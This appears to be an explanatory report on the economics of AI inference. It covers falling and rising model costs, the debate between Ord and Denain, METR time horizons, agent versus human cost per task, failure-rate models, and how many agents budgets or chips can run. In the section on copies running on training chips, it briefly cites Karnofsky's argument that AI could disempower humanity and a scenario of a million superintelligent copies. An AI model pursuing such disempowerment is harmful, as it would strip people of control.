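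Three months of one company's index cannot overturn a trend measured over 19 months, but a rise of even 3x a year would have shown up as an increase of about a third in those three months. In November, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* listed two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, as the top two on the Capabilities Index.

Mid-tier models from the large developers are not always much cheaper. On version 4.3.2 of the index, Artificial Analysis gives Anthropic's mid-tier Claude Sonnet 5 a top score of 38, compared with 53 for Astra. At their lowest effort settings, Sonnet 5 cost $0.51 per task and Astra $0.82. *Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed* reports that Google's mid-tier model of May 2026 cost more to run on the index than Gemini 3.1 Pro, its flagship from February, although Epoch AI rates the two as almost equal in capability (154.4 and 154.6).

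The very low prices come from models that score below the best. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, pointed to DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight model that scored 50 on the summer's version of the index for about $0.028 per task. The models that beat it cost between $0.40 and $3 per task. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium* found a similar gap on business tasks, where Fable 5 cost over 100 times as much as DeepSeek V4 Pro and scored 12 points higher.

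Whether 12 more points are worth 100 times the price depends on the task. A customer paying $3.48 for a task that would otherwise take an employee an hour may not care that a weaker model would do it for three cents, especially if someone has to find and correct its mistakes.

### Is the burden permanent?

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, argues that recent AI progress has come increasingly from spending more on each use, and that this will be a lasting economic burden. Unlike training costs, inference costs recur with every answer, so wider use does not make gains that depend on longer answers any cheaper.

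His argument rests on two claims about reinforcement learning. The first is that it improves models mainly by teaching them to make good use of longer outputs, which customers have to pay for to get the benefit. The second is that more of this training is a very expensive way to raise scores. Ord compares the two halves of OpenAI's o1 chart. About 100 times more inference raised the AIME score from 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from 33% to 66%. Since the training line is about half as steep, he concludes that matching the gain from 100 times more inference would take 10,000 times more training.

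Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI agrees that reinforcement learning makes new tasks possible largely through longer outputs, and that the first users of a new capability can face high costs. But he doubts that these costs stay high. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath. GPT-5.2 reached the same score in December with about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold in eight months, equivalent to 5x a year.

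Denain estimates that the general trend is for the cost of a given capability to fall very roughly 5x to 10x a year. He imagines an AI that can copy the web interface of a complex economic model for $50,000. At 10x a year, the same job would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. But this is a software task, and Emberson and Roodman later found that costs on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering benchmark, fell only about 3.6x a year. At that rate, the job would still cost nearly $4,000 after two years.

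Ord's cost figures show what new capabilities cost at first, but not how those prices change afterwards, because he examined only models that were among the best when they were released.

Denain also questions the 10,000x figure. OpenAI removed the numbers from the chart's computation axis, and the slopes are based on only a few points. Ord checked his estimate against later models and found it broadly consistent. But other research on reinforcement learning, at a much smaller scale, found that one method improved scores more than twice as fast as another for the same increase in computation. OpenAI had little reason to use computation efficiently at the time of o1, when reinforcement learning was a small part of the total training cost. The 10,000x figure is therefore best treated as a description of one early training run.

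His reply has limits, several of which he states. Models below a certain size may be unable to act as capable agents, however well a developer trains them. Small models distilled from larger ones tend to be more brittle than their benchmark scores suggest, so part of the measured saving may disappear in real work.

Both sides also need to separate two reasons for rising costs, a distinction made in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* by Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. A model may use more tokens because it thinks longer about the same problem or because it has taken on a larger one. In the second case, the higher cost is no more alarming than a builder charging more for a house than for a shed. Redwood Research thinks most recent progress probably does not come from unsustainable spending on inference. Similarly, Fable 5.1's cost per task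 jumped between September and November because of a change in the index, not in the model.

The positions are easier to reconcile if we consider a buyer with a fixed budget. Suppose the cost of any given score falls tenfold each year, the cost of a new record rises tenfold each year, and the buyer can just afford today's record. Next year's record will cost ten times the budget when it appears, and the buyer will be able to afford it a year later. After two years, the buyer can afford a record that is one year old, so the best score within the budget has advanced half as fast as the record.

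More generally, if the cost of a given score falls by a factor of f each year and the cost of the record rises by a factor of g, the buyer advances at this fraction of the ceiling's speed:

ln f / (ln f + ln g)

With the 5.3x annual fall on GPQA Diamond and a record cost that rises 3x a year, the fraction is 60%. If the record cost rises 18x a year instead, the fraction is 37%. The constant-cost regression gave 68% for GPQA Diamond, fairly close to the 60% figure, though all of these numbers come from the same dataset.

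On these assumptions, Denain is right that any particular task becomes affordable fairly soon, and Ord is right that a buyer who cannot spend more keeps falling further behind the best model. At 60% of the ceiling's speed, the buyer falls about five months further behind every year. If the cost of the record stops rising, g equals 1 and the gap stays constant.

The figures from the summer of 2026 are consistent with g near or below 1, but there are reasons to expect further price increases. According to Willison, Google is scheduled to double its prices for Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon on 1 December. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* predicts that a shortage of computing power would raise the price of the best models, while everyday users would move to smaller models that soon match today's best.

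## Do AI agents cost less than people for the same task?

Even a very expensive model can save money if a person would charge more for the same work. Comparing their costs requires tasks that both people and AI agents have attempted, and much of the debate relies on the tasks METR uses to measure time horizons.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR calculates an agent's 50% time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of its tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The length of a task is the geometric mean of their successful completion times. METR then runs each agent about six times on every task and fits a logistic curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the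 predicted chance of success is 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the tasks, measured in human time, and not how long the agent works. On tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
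| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | tested March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The first four values come from METR's January 2026 table, and a correction in March lowered the recent ones by up to 20%. METR considers any reading above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or 3.3x a year. Growth has since sped up. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January revision, estimates growth at about 10x a year, and METR itself estimated a doubling every 89 days for models since 2024.

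These values are less exact than they look. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes on METR's original set of tasks and 3.6 hours on the larger set that replaced it. METR (2026) warns that many people overstate the measure's precision.

Unlike most paid work, the tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring. The people METR hires don't know the code beforehand, so they take longer than an employee who works with it every day. A comparison based on their times therefore overstates what the employer would pay a person for the work, which makes the agent look cheaper by comparison.

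### Hourly rates for agents

If an agent spends $6 on a task that takes a person two hours, its cost per human-hour is $3. If the person earns $120 an hour, the ratio of AI cost to human cost is $6 to $240, or 1/40. At a fixed wage, the two measures are proportional. Both use the cost of an attempt, whether or not it succeeds. At the 50% horizon, half of all attempts fail, so the cost per success is about twice as high.

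In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord (2025) used the first measure to examine whether rising costs explain the growth in time horizons. If agents can do tasks three times as long each year and their costs also triple, they stay equally competitive with people, but if costs grow faster than horizons, the record-setting agents become less practical every year.

METR's total spending doesn't show whether agents cost less than people, because METR keeps running a model until its performance stops improving, and sometimes far longer. Ord therefore used a chart METR published with its GPT-5 results, which shows how several models' horizons grow with spending per task. Both axes are logarithmic, so every fixed hourly cost appears as a straight line with a slope of 1. For each model, Ord found the line that just touches its curve. The point of contact, which he calls the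 sweet spot, gives the model's lowest hourly cost. Spending 1% more lengthens the horizon by more than 1% before that point and by less than 1% after it.

| | Hourly cost on shorter tasks | Hourly cost near its limit |
|---|---|---|
| Human engineer | $120 | $120 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | $0.40 (sweet spot) | – |
| Grok 4 | $0.40 (sweet spot) | $13 |
| GPT-5 | $13 (45-minute tasks) | $120 (2-hour tasks) |
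| o3 | $40 (sweet spot) | $350 (1.5-hour tasks) |

Each model becomes much more expensive as tasks approach the limit of what it can do. At these rates, GPT-5 costs about $10 for a 45-minute task and $240 for a two-hour one, roughly 25 times as much for a task less than three times as long. An o3 attempt at a 1.5-hour task costs about $525, compared with $180 for the engineer.

Ord also found that models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, both at the sweet spot and at a "saturation point", where it takes 10% more spending to lengthen the horizon by 1%. He calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially and that unsustainable spending explains part of METR's trend. If so, practical use of agents would lag further and further behind the published horizons.

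He lists several weaknesses. The chart covers few models, he calculated no trend line, and he didn't plot hourly cost against release date. METR also seems to have estimated the prices of OpenAI's reasoning models from those of o1, so their true costs could be several times lower. The highest rates in the table belong to OpenAI models, so correcting the estimates could weaken the pattern considerably. Grok 4 came out about a year after Sonnet 3.5 but had the same lowest hourly cost.

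### Costs relative to human pay

Redwood Research's reply uses the ratio of AI cost to human cost, because longer tasks should cost more whether an AI or a person does them. Only a rising ratio would mean that AI is becoming less affordable.

Redwood Research found no such rise. For tasks at a model's own time horizon, the ratio of AI cost to human cost was no higher for newer models than for older ones. Among tasks that models completed, the ratio was no higher for longer tasks than for shorter ones. Redwood also found that when models could spend at most 1/32 of the human cost, their time horizons still doubled about every three months.

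At $120 an hour, that limit is $3.75 per human-hour. With this limit, the doubling time is about the same as the 89 days METR found without one, so most of the recent growth was available to buyers with modest budgets. This is hard to reconcile with Ord's claim about unsustainable spending. The ratio of AI to human cost could still have risen below the limit, since Sonnet 3.5 at its sweet spot cost only 1/300 of the human rate, and a model could cost nearly ten times that and stay under the limit.

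The two analyses use different data and look at different parts of the cost curve. Ord read a few models' curves from a published chart and focused on the points where extra spending stops helping. Redwood Research compared spending with human cost for individual tasks, and its finding about longer tasks covers only completed ones, so it excludes money spent on failures. The prices of OpenAI's models also matter, because at a best rate of $40 an hour, o3 would cost a third of the human rate and could achieve almost nothing under the 1/32 limit. Either that price is far too high or other models account for most of the growth under the limit.

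Ord's finding that each model gets expensive near its limit holds up, so a published horizon overstates what the model can do at a sensible price. His claim that hourly costs rise from one generation to the next has little support. The evidence on both sides comes from automatically scored software tasks.

### Putting experts on the cost frontier

Erol and colleagues also apply cost per success, which they call cost-of-pass, to human experts. They estimate an expert's fee from the qualifications needed, the going rate for people who have them, and the time a problem takes. The AIME mathematics competition, for example, allows three hours for 15 problems, or 12 minutes each. They assume that a qualified expert is almost always right.

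For each problem, the calculation uses the cheaper of the model and the expert, then averages these costs over the benchmark. With GPT-4o as the only available model, the average AIME problem costs $14.01, compared with $2.03 with o3-mini. On the science exam GPQA Diamond, the same change lowers the average only from $14.07 to $8.18. An attempt by o3-mini costs little, so most of the $8.18 is presumably experts' fees for questions the model cannot answer. The calculation assumes that the buyer knows in advance which questions those are. A real buyer would have to find out, and might accept some wrong answers in the process.

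The annual declines mentioned earlier, 24.5x on the mathematics test MATH-500 and 3.2x on AIME, cover May 2024 to February 2025. They apply only to the part of the cost above a fixed minimum, because the fitted curve falls towards that minimum instead of zero. On GPQA Diamond, most of the fall came with the first few models, and the cost then levelled off.

### The budget at which people become cheaper

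Much real work has no single correct answer, and more effort gives a better result. For such work, METR (2026) proposed the expenditure horizon in July. This is the budget at which a person and an agent would achieve the same improvement. The agent would achieve more than the person on a smaller budget and less on a larger one.

METR applied the measure to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible on fixed hardware. Interviews with two leading contributors, along with a language model's estimates of the effort behind each entry, suggested that a 1% speedup takes about 16 hours of human work. METR values this work at $150 an hour and rounds the total to $2,500. The contributors spent most of their time on ideas that failed, and the interview estimates include at least some of that time.

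Six models then worked on the March 2026 record, with up to $10,000 each. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. The other four had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300. The best two were Opus 4.8, with a speedup of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5, with about 1%.

The results depend heavily on the estimate of human cost:

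| Human cost of a 1% speedup | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Computing time for experiments made up 70–90% of the agents' costs in most runs, so cheaper tokens would have saved little. METR thinks that its setup was wasteful, since the agents had constant access to 32 high-end chips, but that they probably would not have found larger speedups with a more economical one. The contest's maintainer judged only about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's good enough to adopt.

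If an agent beats a person at $1,000, running it twice for $2,000 does not double the gain. METR's explanation is that agents can find only certain kinds of improvement. Once they have found those, more spending gains little, while people keep finding others. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that newer models, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, have come out since the ones METR tested.

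### What happens beyond the time horizon

A simple model shows why costs can rise so steeply on long tasks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in the time a person would need. This would happen if a task were a long chain of steps and any mistake ruined the whole attempt. The 50% time horizon h then works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. For a task of length T,

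chance of success = 2^(−T/h).

If an attempt costs c dollars per human-hour, the buyer pays cT for each one and needs 2^(T/h) of them on average, so

expected cost per success = c · T · 2^(T/h).

Take an agent with a two-hour horizon that costs $5 per human-hour, and a person who earns $120 an hour:

| Task length | Chance of success | Cost of one attempt | Agent's cost per success | Person's cost |
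|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 71% | $5 | $7 | $120 |
| 2 hours | 50% | $10 | $20 | $240 |
| 4 hours | 25% | $20 | $80 | $480 |
| 8 hours | 6.3% | $40 | $640 | $960 |
| 16 hours | 0.4% | $80 | $20,480 | $1,920 |

The agent is still a third cheaper at eight hours, yet more than ten times as expensive at 16. With w as the person's hourly wage, the two costs are equal at a task length of

h · log₂(w/c),

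which is 9.2 hours here. Lower prices raise this break-even length surprisingly little. If the agent's hourly cost fell 13-fold, the average annual rate for a fixed benchmark score, the break-even length would rise by 7.4 hours, to 16.6. If the horizon grew tenfold instead, it would rise to 92 hours.

The person's costs in this table are too low if people also fail. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of around 1.5 hours and a little over 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks. With similar failure rates on eight-hour tasks, an employer who pays for failed attempts would spend considerably more than $960 per success.

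The agent's hourly cost is also unlikely to stay at $5 for every task length. Ord estimates that GPT-5 costs $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. At a 50% success rate, each success would cost $480, twice the engineer's fee.

### Does the failure rate stay constant?

Ord showed that his curve fits METR's data roughly as well as METR's own, with one fewer parameter. It predicts that the 80% horizon is 0.32 times as long as the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which is within the margin of error. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) tested more directly how success rates decline as tasks get longer, using 10,664 agent runs. A constant proportional decline gave the best fit in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, the decline followed a threshold, with strong models staying almost perfect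 up to a critical length.

Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a curve that lets the failure rate change during a task:

chance of success = 2^(−(T/h)^k).

The failure rate is constant when k is 1 but falls over the course of a task when k is below 1, so an agent that has survived the early steps is less likely to fail at later ones. Hamilton estimated k at between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. This persuaded Ord, and in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026) he withdrew his earlier hypothesis.

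The change makes long tasks much cheaper for the agent. With k at 0.6, the example agent's cost per success on the 16-hour task falls from $20,480 to about $890, less than half the person's cost. The break-even length rises from 9.2 hours to about 25 hours. On very short tasks, the agent does slightly worse than before.

But Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, argues that the success curve cannot show whether the failure rate falls during a task, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. If some are easy for the agent and others nearly impossible, the longer tasks it completes will mostly be easy ones, and average success will decline slowly even if the failure rate within each task is constant or rising. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

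Repeated runs of the same task help separate the two explanations. Suppose an agent succeeds in half its attempts at two-hour tasks. If it has a 50% chance on every task, two runs of the same task will both succeed a quarter of the time. If it always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, both runs will succeed half the time. Zhao compared these rates in METR's data and found no evidence of falling failure rates within tasks. For five leading models in the older data, the results pointed to rising rates. In the newer data, the results depended on whether METR had timed people on the tasks or estimated how long they would take.

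The calculation also assumes that a long task is like a short one continued, which METR's data cannot confirm. A rising rate could mean that tasks that take people longer are disproportionately hard for agents. How often repeated runs agree is more useful to a buyer. Zhao cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian in which 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs had the same outcome every time, compared with the roughly 60% that would be expected if the runs were independent.

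### Retrying, or giving up

Retrying a failed task is often a waste of money when repeated runs usually have the same outcome. METR reports that GPT-5 always solved about a third of tasks close to its horizon, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If an attempt costs $10 and has a 50% chance of success on the mixed tasks, allowing up to four attempts per task would complete 65% of all the tasks at about $35 per completion. If every attempt at every task instead had an independent 50% chance of success, the same policy would complete 94% at $20 each. Huang's replay of coding runs, described earlier, also showed small gains from later attempts.

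The $890 figure for the 16-hour task is therefore too low for a buyer who retries until the work is done, because it is the cost of an attempt divided by an average success rate. The $20,480 figure is just as unrealistic, since a sensible buyer would give up and hire a person long before spending that much.

A more realistic policy is to let the agent try once and pay a person if it fails. The expected cost is cT + (1 − p)wT, where p is the chance that the first attempt succeeds. For the two-hour task in the example, this is $130, compared with $240 for hiring a person straight away. For the 16-hour task with a constant failure rate, it is about $1,990, only 4% more than hiring a person straight away. Trying the agent first saves money on average whenever p exceeds c/w, which is about 4% here. The break-even lengths above follow from the same condition, so they also apply to a buyer who tries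 only once.

Spending more on a single answer is not always worthwhile either. Erol and colleagues had models answer each question three or four times and take the majority answer. This did not reduce the cost per success on any of their six benchmarks.

### Checkpoints

Checking the work along the way prevents one mistake from ruining the whole attempt. If the failure rate is constant, a reliable check halfway through the 16-hour task splits it into two eight-hour tasks at $640 each. This lowers the total cost from $20,480 to $1,280, which is less than the person's $1,920. Splitting the task into eight two-hour parts reduces the total to $160.

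These figures exclude the cost of checks, which is close to zero if software can test each part automatically. The eight parts need 16 checks on average. If a person spends half an hour on each check, the checks cost $960 and the total rises to $1,120. The person's time makes up 86% of that total.

Some long tasks cannot be split into independent pieces, and METR chooses tasks of this kind. It therefore counts a thousand one-hour problems as one-hour tasks, not as a thousand-hour task. A typical long task in its suite might be debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals a new problem. Such a task may have no obvious halfway point, or no way to tell whether the first half is right.

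### Paying someone to check

The agent's output also needs checking at the end unless the buyer can tolerate failures. Very few tasks are short enough to skip this check. With a constant failure rate, an agent with a two-hour horizon reaches 99% reliability only on tasks that take a person less than two minutes. If the failure rate falls during the task, with k at 0.6, the limit is about six seconds. Ord considers these estimates deeply uncertain, because two curves that fit METR's data about equally well can give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of 20.

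Suppose a person earning $120 an hour checks every attempt, and this takes 10% of the time the task itself would take. Checking then costs $12 per human-hour of work, more than twice the $5 for the agent. The break-even lengths become much shorter:

| | Constant failure rate | Falling failure rate (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Free automatic checking | 9.2 hours | 25 hours |
| A person checks each attempt | 5.6 hours | 11 hours |
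| A person checks, and the agent is free | 6.6 hours | 15 hours |

Even if the agent cost nothing, the break-even length with a constant failure rate would rise by only an hour, because the person would still have to check every failed attempt. Falling token prices therefore matter most for work that software can check, such as code with good tests. METR has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when an automatic test scores it, so passing the tests may not be enough.

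The break-even length is proportional to the horizon, so with the 12-hour horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, every figure in the table would be six times as large, and the 5.6 hours would become 34. This calculation assumes the same $5 an hour and extrapolates the success curve well beyond the 16 hours that METR can measure reliably.

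## How many agents can a given budget or stock of chips run?

Once a developer has trained a model, anyone with access to it can run many copies at the same time. The number of agents a customer can run depends on their budget and the price of tokens, while the number a chip owner can run depends on how many tokens the chips can process.

### What a budget buys

The number of agents that a budget can support is

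agents = spending per hour / (tokens per agent-hour × price per token).

The number of tokens per agent-hour is hard to estimate. Agents read far more tokens than they write because the model takes the whole session as input at every step. Epoch AI uses 25 input tokens per output token as typical of coding agents. Most of that input is cached. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports a cache hit rate above 95% for its benchmark of long coding sessions.

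Suppose an agent writes 100,000 tokens an hour and reads 2.5 million, of which 95% are cached. The table uses list prices from September 2026 for one leading model and one cheap one.

| | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Output (100,000 tokens) | $5.00 | $0.050 |
| New input (125,000 tokens) | $1.25 | $0.013 |
| Cached input (2,375,000 tokens) | $0.59 | $0.024 |
| Cost per agent-hour | $6.84 | $0.086 |
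| Average price per million tokens | $2.63 | $0.033 |
| Agents for $1,000 an hour | 146 | 11,600 |

The same $1,000 would pay about eight engineers at $120 an hour. Without caching, the Fable agent would cost $30 an hour, and the budget would cover only 33 agents. With caching, the budget would cover about 180 agents running the newer Fable 5.2, assuming that its cached input is 20% cheaper, like its other input and output.

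If the cost of a fixed level of quality falls by a factor of 13 a year, the average rate on benchmarks, $1,000 an hour will pay for about 1,900 agents as good as Fable 5.1 after one year and 24,700 after two. At the slower rate for SWE-bench Verified, a factor of 3.6 a year, it will pay for about 530 after one year. Part of this gain comes from models needing fewer tokens for the same job, so the budget may pay for fewer agents than this, each doing more work.

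The number of agents running the best available model can stay the same or fall. If next year's best model also costs $6.84 an hour, the budget still covers 146 agents, though each is more capable. If it costs three times as much, the budget covers 49. A customer who moved from Opus 5 to Fable 5, at twice the price per token, could run half as many agents on the same budget if each agent used the same number of tokens.

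### What a stock of chips can do

For each token, a model performs about two arithmetic operations per active parameter, one multiplication and one addition. If P is the number of active parameters, then

agents = (chip operations per second × utilisation) / (2P × tokens per second per agent).

Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, has 32 billion active parameters and so needs about 64 billion operations per token. Nvidia's GB200 chip can perform 10 quadrillion operations per second at 4-bit precision. At full utilisation, one chip would process about 156,000 tokens per second, enough for nearly 4,500 agents at 35 tokens per second, which is roughly the slowest speed that Epoch AI thinks users will accept.

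Real systems run far fewer agents. Epoch AI modelled the process and calibrated its model on 111 real test runs. It estimates that a rack of 72 GB200 chips can generate 400,000 tokens per second if each request has 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. This works out at about 160 agents per chip, less than 4% of the theoretical number. That percentage understates how busy the chips are, because it leaves out the eight input tokens they process for every output token. Including those, the chips run at about a third of their peak.

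Longer inputs reduce the number much further. Epoch AI applied its model to the 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, which make up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. The last two columns convert its results into the number of agents, at 35 tokens per second each.

| Input per 1,000 output tokens | Output tokens per second, all chips | Agents | Agents per chip |
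|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 570 million | 170 |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 170 million | 50 |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 14 million | 4 |

The last row is probably too low for agents. Epoch AI treats each request as a single turn with entirely new input, but late in a long session, most of an agent's input is already cached. The chips can then skip much of the arithmetic, though they still have to store the cached text.

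### Memory limits

The KV cache holds intermediate results for every token in an agent's context, and the model reads them each time it writes a new token. For Kimi K2.6, these results take up about 35 kilobytes per token, so an agent with a context of 128,000 tokens needs 4.5 gigabytes. The GB200 rack has 13.4 terabytes of fast memory, and the model takes up 0.5 terabytes of it. That leaves room for about 2,900 agents, or 40 per chip, however fast the chips calculate.

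Cached tokens are cheap, but they still use scarce hardware. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reports that cached prompts make up more than 85% of the tokens agents use on OpenRouter.

A recent benchmark, AA-AgentPerf, measures agents per chip directly. According to NVIDIA, it replays recorded coding sessions and counts how many agents a system can serve at a required speed. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* also expresses throughput per megawatt and per dollar of hourly chip rental, and the per-dollar figure can be used to estimate how many agents a given budget can run.

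Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports that Nvidia got 57.5 agents per chip on its GB300 and 1.4 on the older H200, a 41-fold difference, with the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro. Epoch AI's index of inference performance puts the difference at 8-fold, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). Even that index may overstate the GB300's performance, because a check with the model Kimi K3 found about half the predicted throughput. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in the newer chip, and a strict speed requirement can make an older chip look almost useless. Any count of agents per chip could easily be wrong by a factor of several.

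### Speed against cost

Batching makes each token cheaper because, at each step, the rack reads the model's 500 gigabytes of parameters once for all its agents. But every agent adds its own KV cache to read and its own arithmetic, so each agent's next token takes longer to generate.

The table shows this trade-off for Kimi K2.6 on a GB200 rack, with 8,000 input tokens per 1,000 output tokens. The calculation uses Epoch AI's estimates that real systems reach 65% of peak arithmetic speed and 30% of peak memory speed, with a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per token. It leaves out speculative sampling.

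| Agents on the rack | Tokens per second, each agent | Tokens per second, whole rack | Relative cost per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 124 | 12,400 | 29 |
| 1,000 | 105 | 105,000 | 3.4 |
| 5,000 | 60 | 302,000 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 36 | 356,000 | 1 |

Cutting the number of agents from 10,000 to 5,000 makes each one about 70% faster and raises the cost per token by only 18%. Doubling the speed again costs about 24 times as much per token.

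*Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) models this trade-off more fully and includes the network between chips. A provider can make each agent faster by splitting the language model across more chips, so that each chip has less to read. The chips must then exchange more results, and at some point the network becomes the bottleneck. For a given cost per token, Erdil searches over batch sizes and ways of splitting the language model to find the highest possible speed. This gives a curve of speed against cost for each language model.

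The number of agents a stock of chips can run depends on the speed chosen for each agent. Whether many slow agents can replace a few fast ones depends on how much of the work can be done in parallel.

### Copies on the training chips

An older way to estimate the number of agents uses only the training run. Whoever trains a model needs a very large number of chips, and those chips can run copies of it when training ends. Holden Karnofsky argued this way in his 2022 Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, about the danger of AI systems disempowering humanity.

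Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of training text. Two are for processing the token, as in inference, and the other four are for working out how to adjust the parameters. A model with P parameters and D training tokens therefore takes 6PD operations to train. Inference takes 2P operations per token, so the same computation can process

6PD / 2P = 3D tokens.

The model's size doesn't affect the result, because training and inference computation both scale with it. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, the computation used for training is enough for 45 trillion tokens of inference. If training took 100 days, the same chips can process 5.2 million tokens per second, enough to run about 520,000 agents at 10 tokens per second each for as long as the chips last. Doing the same training in less time requires more chips, which can then run more agents.

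This estimate leaves out input tokens. With 25 input tokens per output token and no caching, the chips process 26 tokens for every output token, and the number of agents they can run falls to 20,000. If 95% of the input is cached, they can run about 231,000.

Utilisation is also usually lower in inference than in training, because writing one token at a time leaves the chips waiting for memory. If the chips reach 40% of their peak in training but only 10% in inference, the number of agents falls from 231,000 to 58,000. If each agent writes 35 tokens per second instead of 10, it falls to about 16,500. Long contexts would reduce it further by adding arithmetic and filling up memory.

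Other omissions make the estimate too low. Inference can use less precise numbers than training, and chips process these numbers faster. Reinforcement learning adds computation that the 6PD formula does not count, and a large developer owns more chips than it uses for one training run.

A developer that rents its chips might also spend its whole budget on training and have nothing left to run the copies. But a model that could do the work of thousands of people would probably attract more money quickly.

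Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, makes a stronger version of the claim in *The Adolescence of Technology*. Based on projected data-centre sizes for about 2027, he expects that the resources used to train a very powerful model could run millions of instances of it at 10 to 100 times human speed. If humans think at about 8 tokens per second, even one million instances at ten times that speed would need 16 times the throughput in the example above. His figures therefore require a much larger stock of chips, relative to the amount of training text, than the example does.

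### Estimates of AI workforces

In 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI had the hardware to run, counting only tasks that AI could already do. It started with about 480,000 H100-equivalents for inference (the H100 is an older Nvidia chip used as a common unit) and guessed that GPT-5 had 50 to 300 billion active parameters. These figures gave a range of 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. A second calculation, based on ChatGPT's message counts, gave about 20 trillion, and the combined estimate had a median of 19 trillion.

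Converting tokens into workers is much more uncertain. People think at around 380 words a minute, or roughly 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. At that rate, OpenAI's capacity would equal 80 million workers. But on METR's tasks, GPT-5 used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens to do an hour of human work. At those rates, it would equal 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch AI's combined estimate was 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

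Some earlier estimates instead divided the computing power of a stock of chips by that of a human brain. If the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, OpenAI's chips would equal only about 100,000 workers. Epoch AI calls this 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but its estimate of 7 million is only 70 times larger.

*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many GB300-equivalent chips could be equipped with the high-bandwidth memory shipped worldwide from 2025 through 2027, then multiplies that by the number of agents per chip. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports the result as 33 to 171 million agents running today's most capable models. The same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents using DeepSeek V4 Pro.

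If Li and Bye used Nvidia's figure for DeepSeek of 57.5 agents per chip, their estimate implies about 33 million chips, each running one to five frontier agents. Delays in building data centres could leave some of these chips idle after they ship.

They also convert the frontier agents into 140 to 700 million full-time employees, because an agent can run all 168 hours of the week. This conversion doesn't account for how much an agent produces per hour. An agent writing 35 tokens a second produces 126,000 tokens an hour. At the rate from METR's tasks, that is equivalent to about 8 to 75 minutes of human work.

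AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about the near future of AI, predicts that by the end of 2027 a single leading developer could run about 1 million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human thinking speed on 6% of its computing power. Each copy would produce 500 words per second, for a total of around 660 million tokens per second. In Epoch AI's model, all the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could write only 500 million tokens per second with 128,000 tokens of input per request. The forecast assumes large gains in algorithmic efficiency and the use of specialised inference chips. The speed alone would require such chips, because each copy would write over five times as fast as the fastest agents in the GB200 table above.

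| Estimate | Hardware | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-compute argument | Chips from one 100-day training run | Any model with 15 trillion training tokens | 520,000 agents, before corrections |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | OpenAI's inference chips | GPT-5 | 7 million workers |
| AI 2027 | 6% of one company's computing power, end of 2027 | Future superintelligent model | 1 million copies at 50x human speed |
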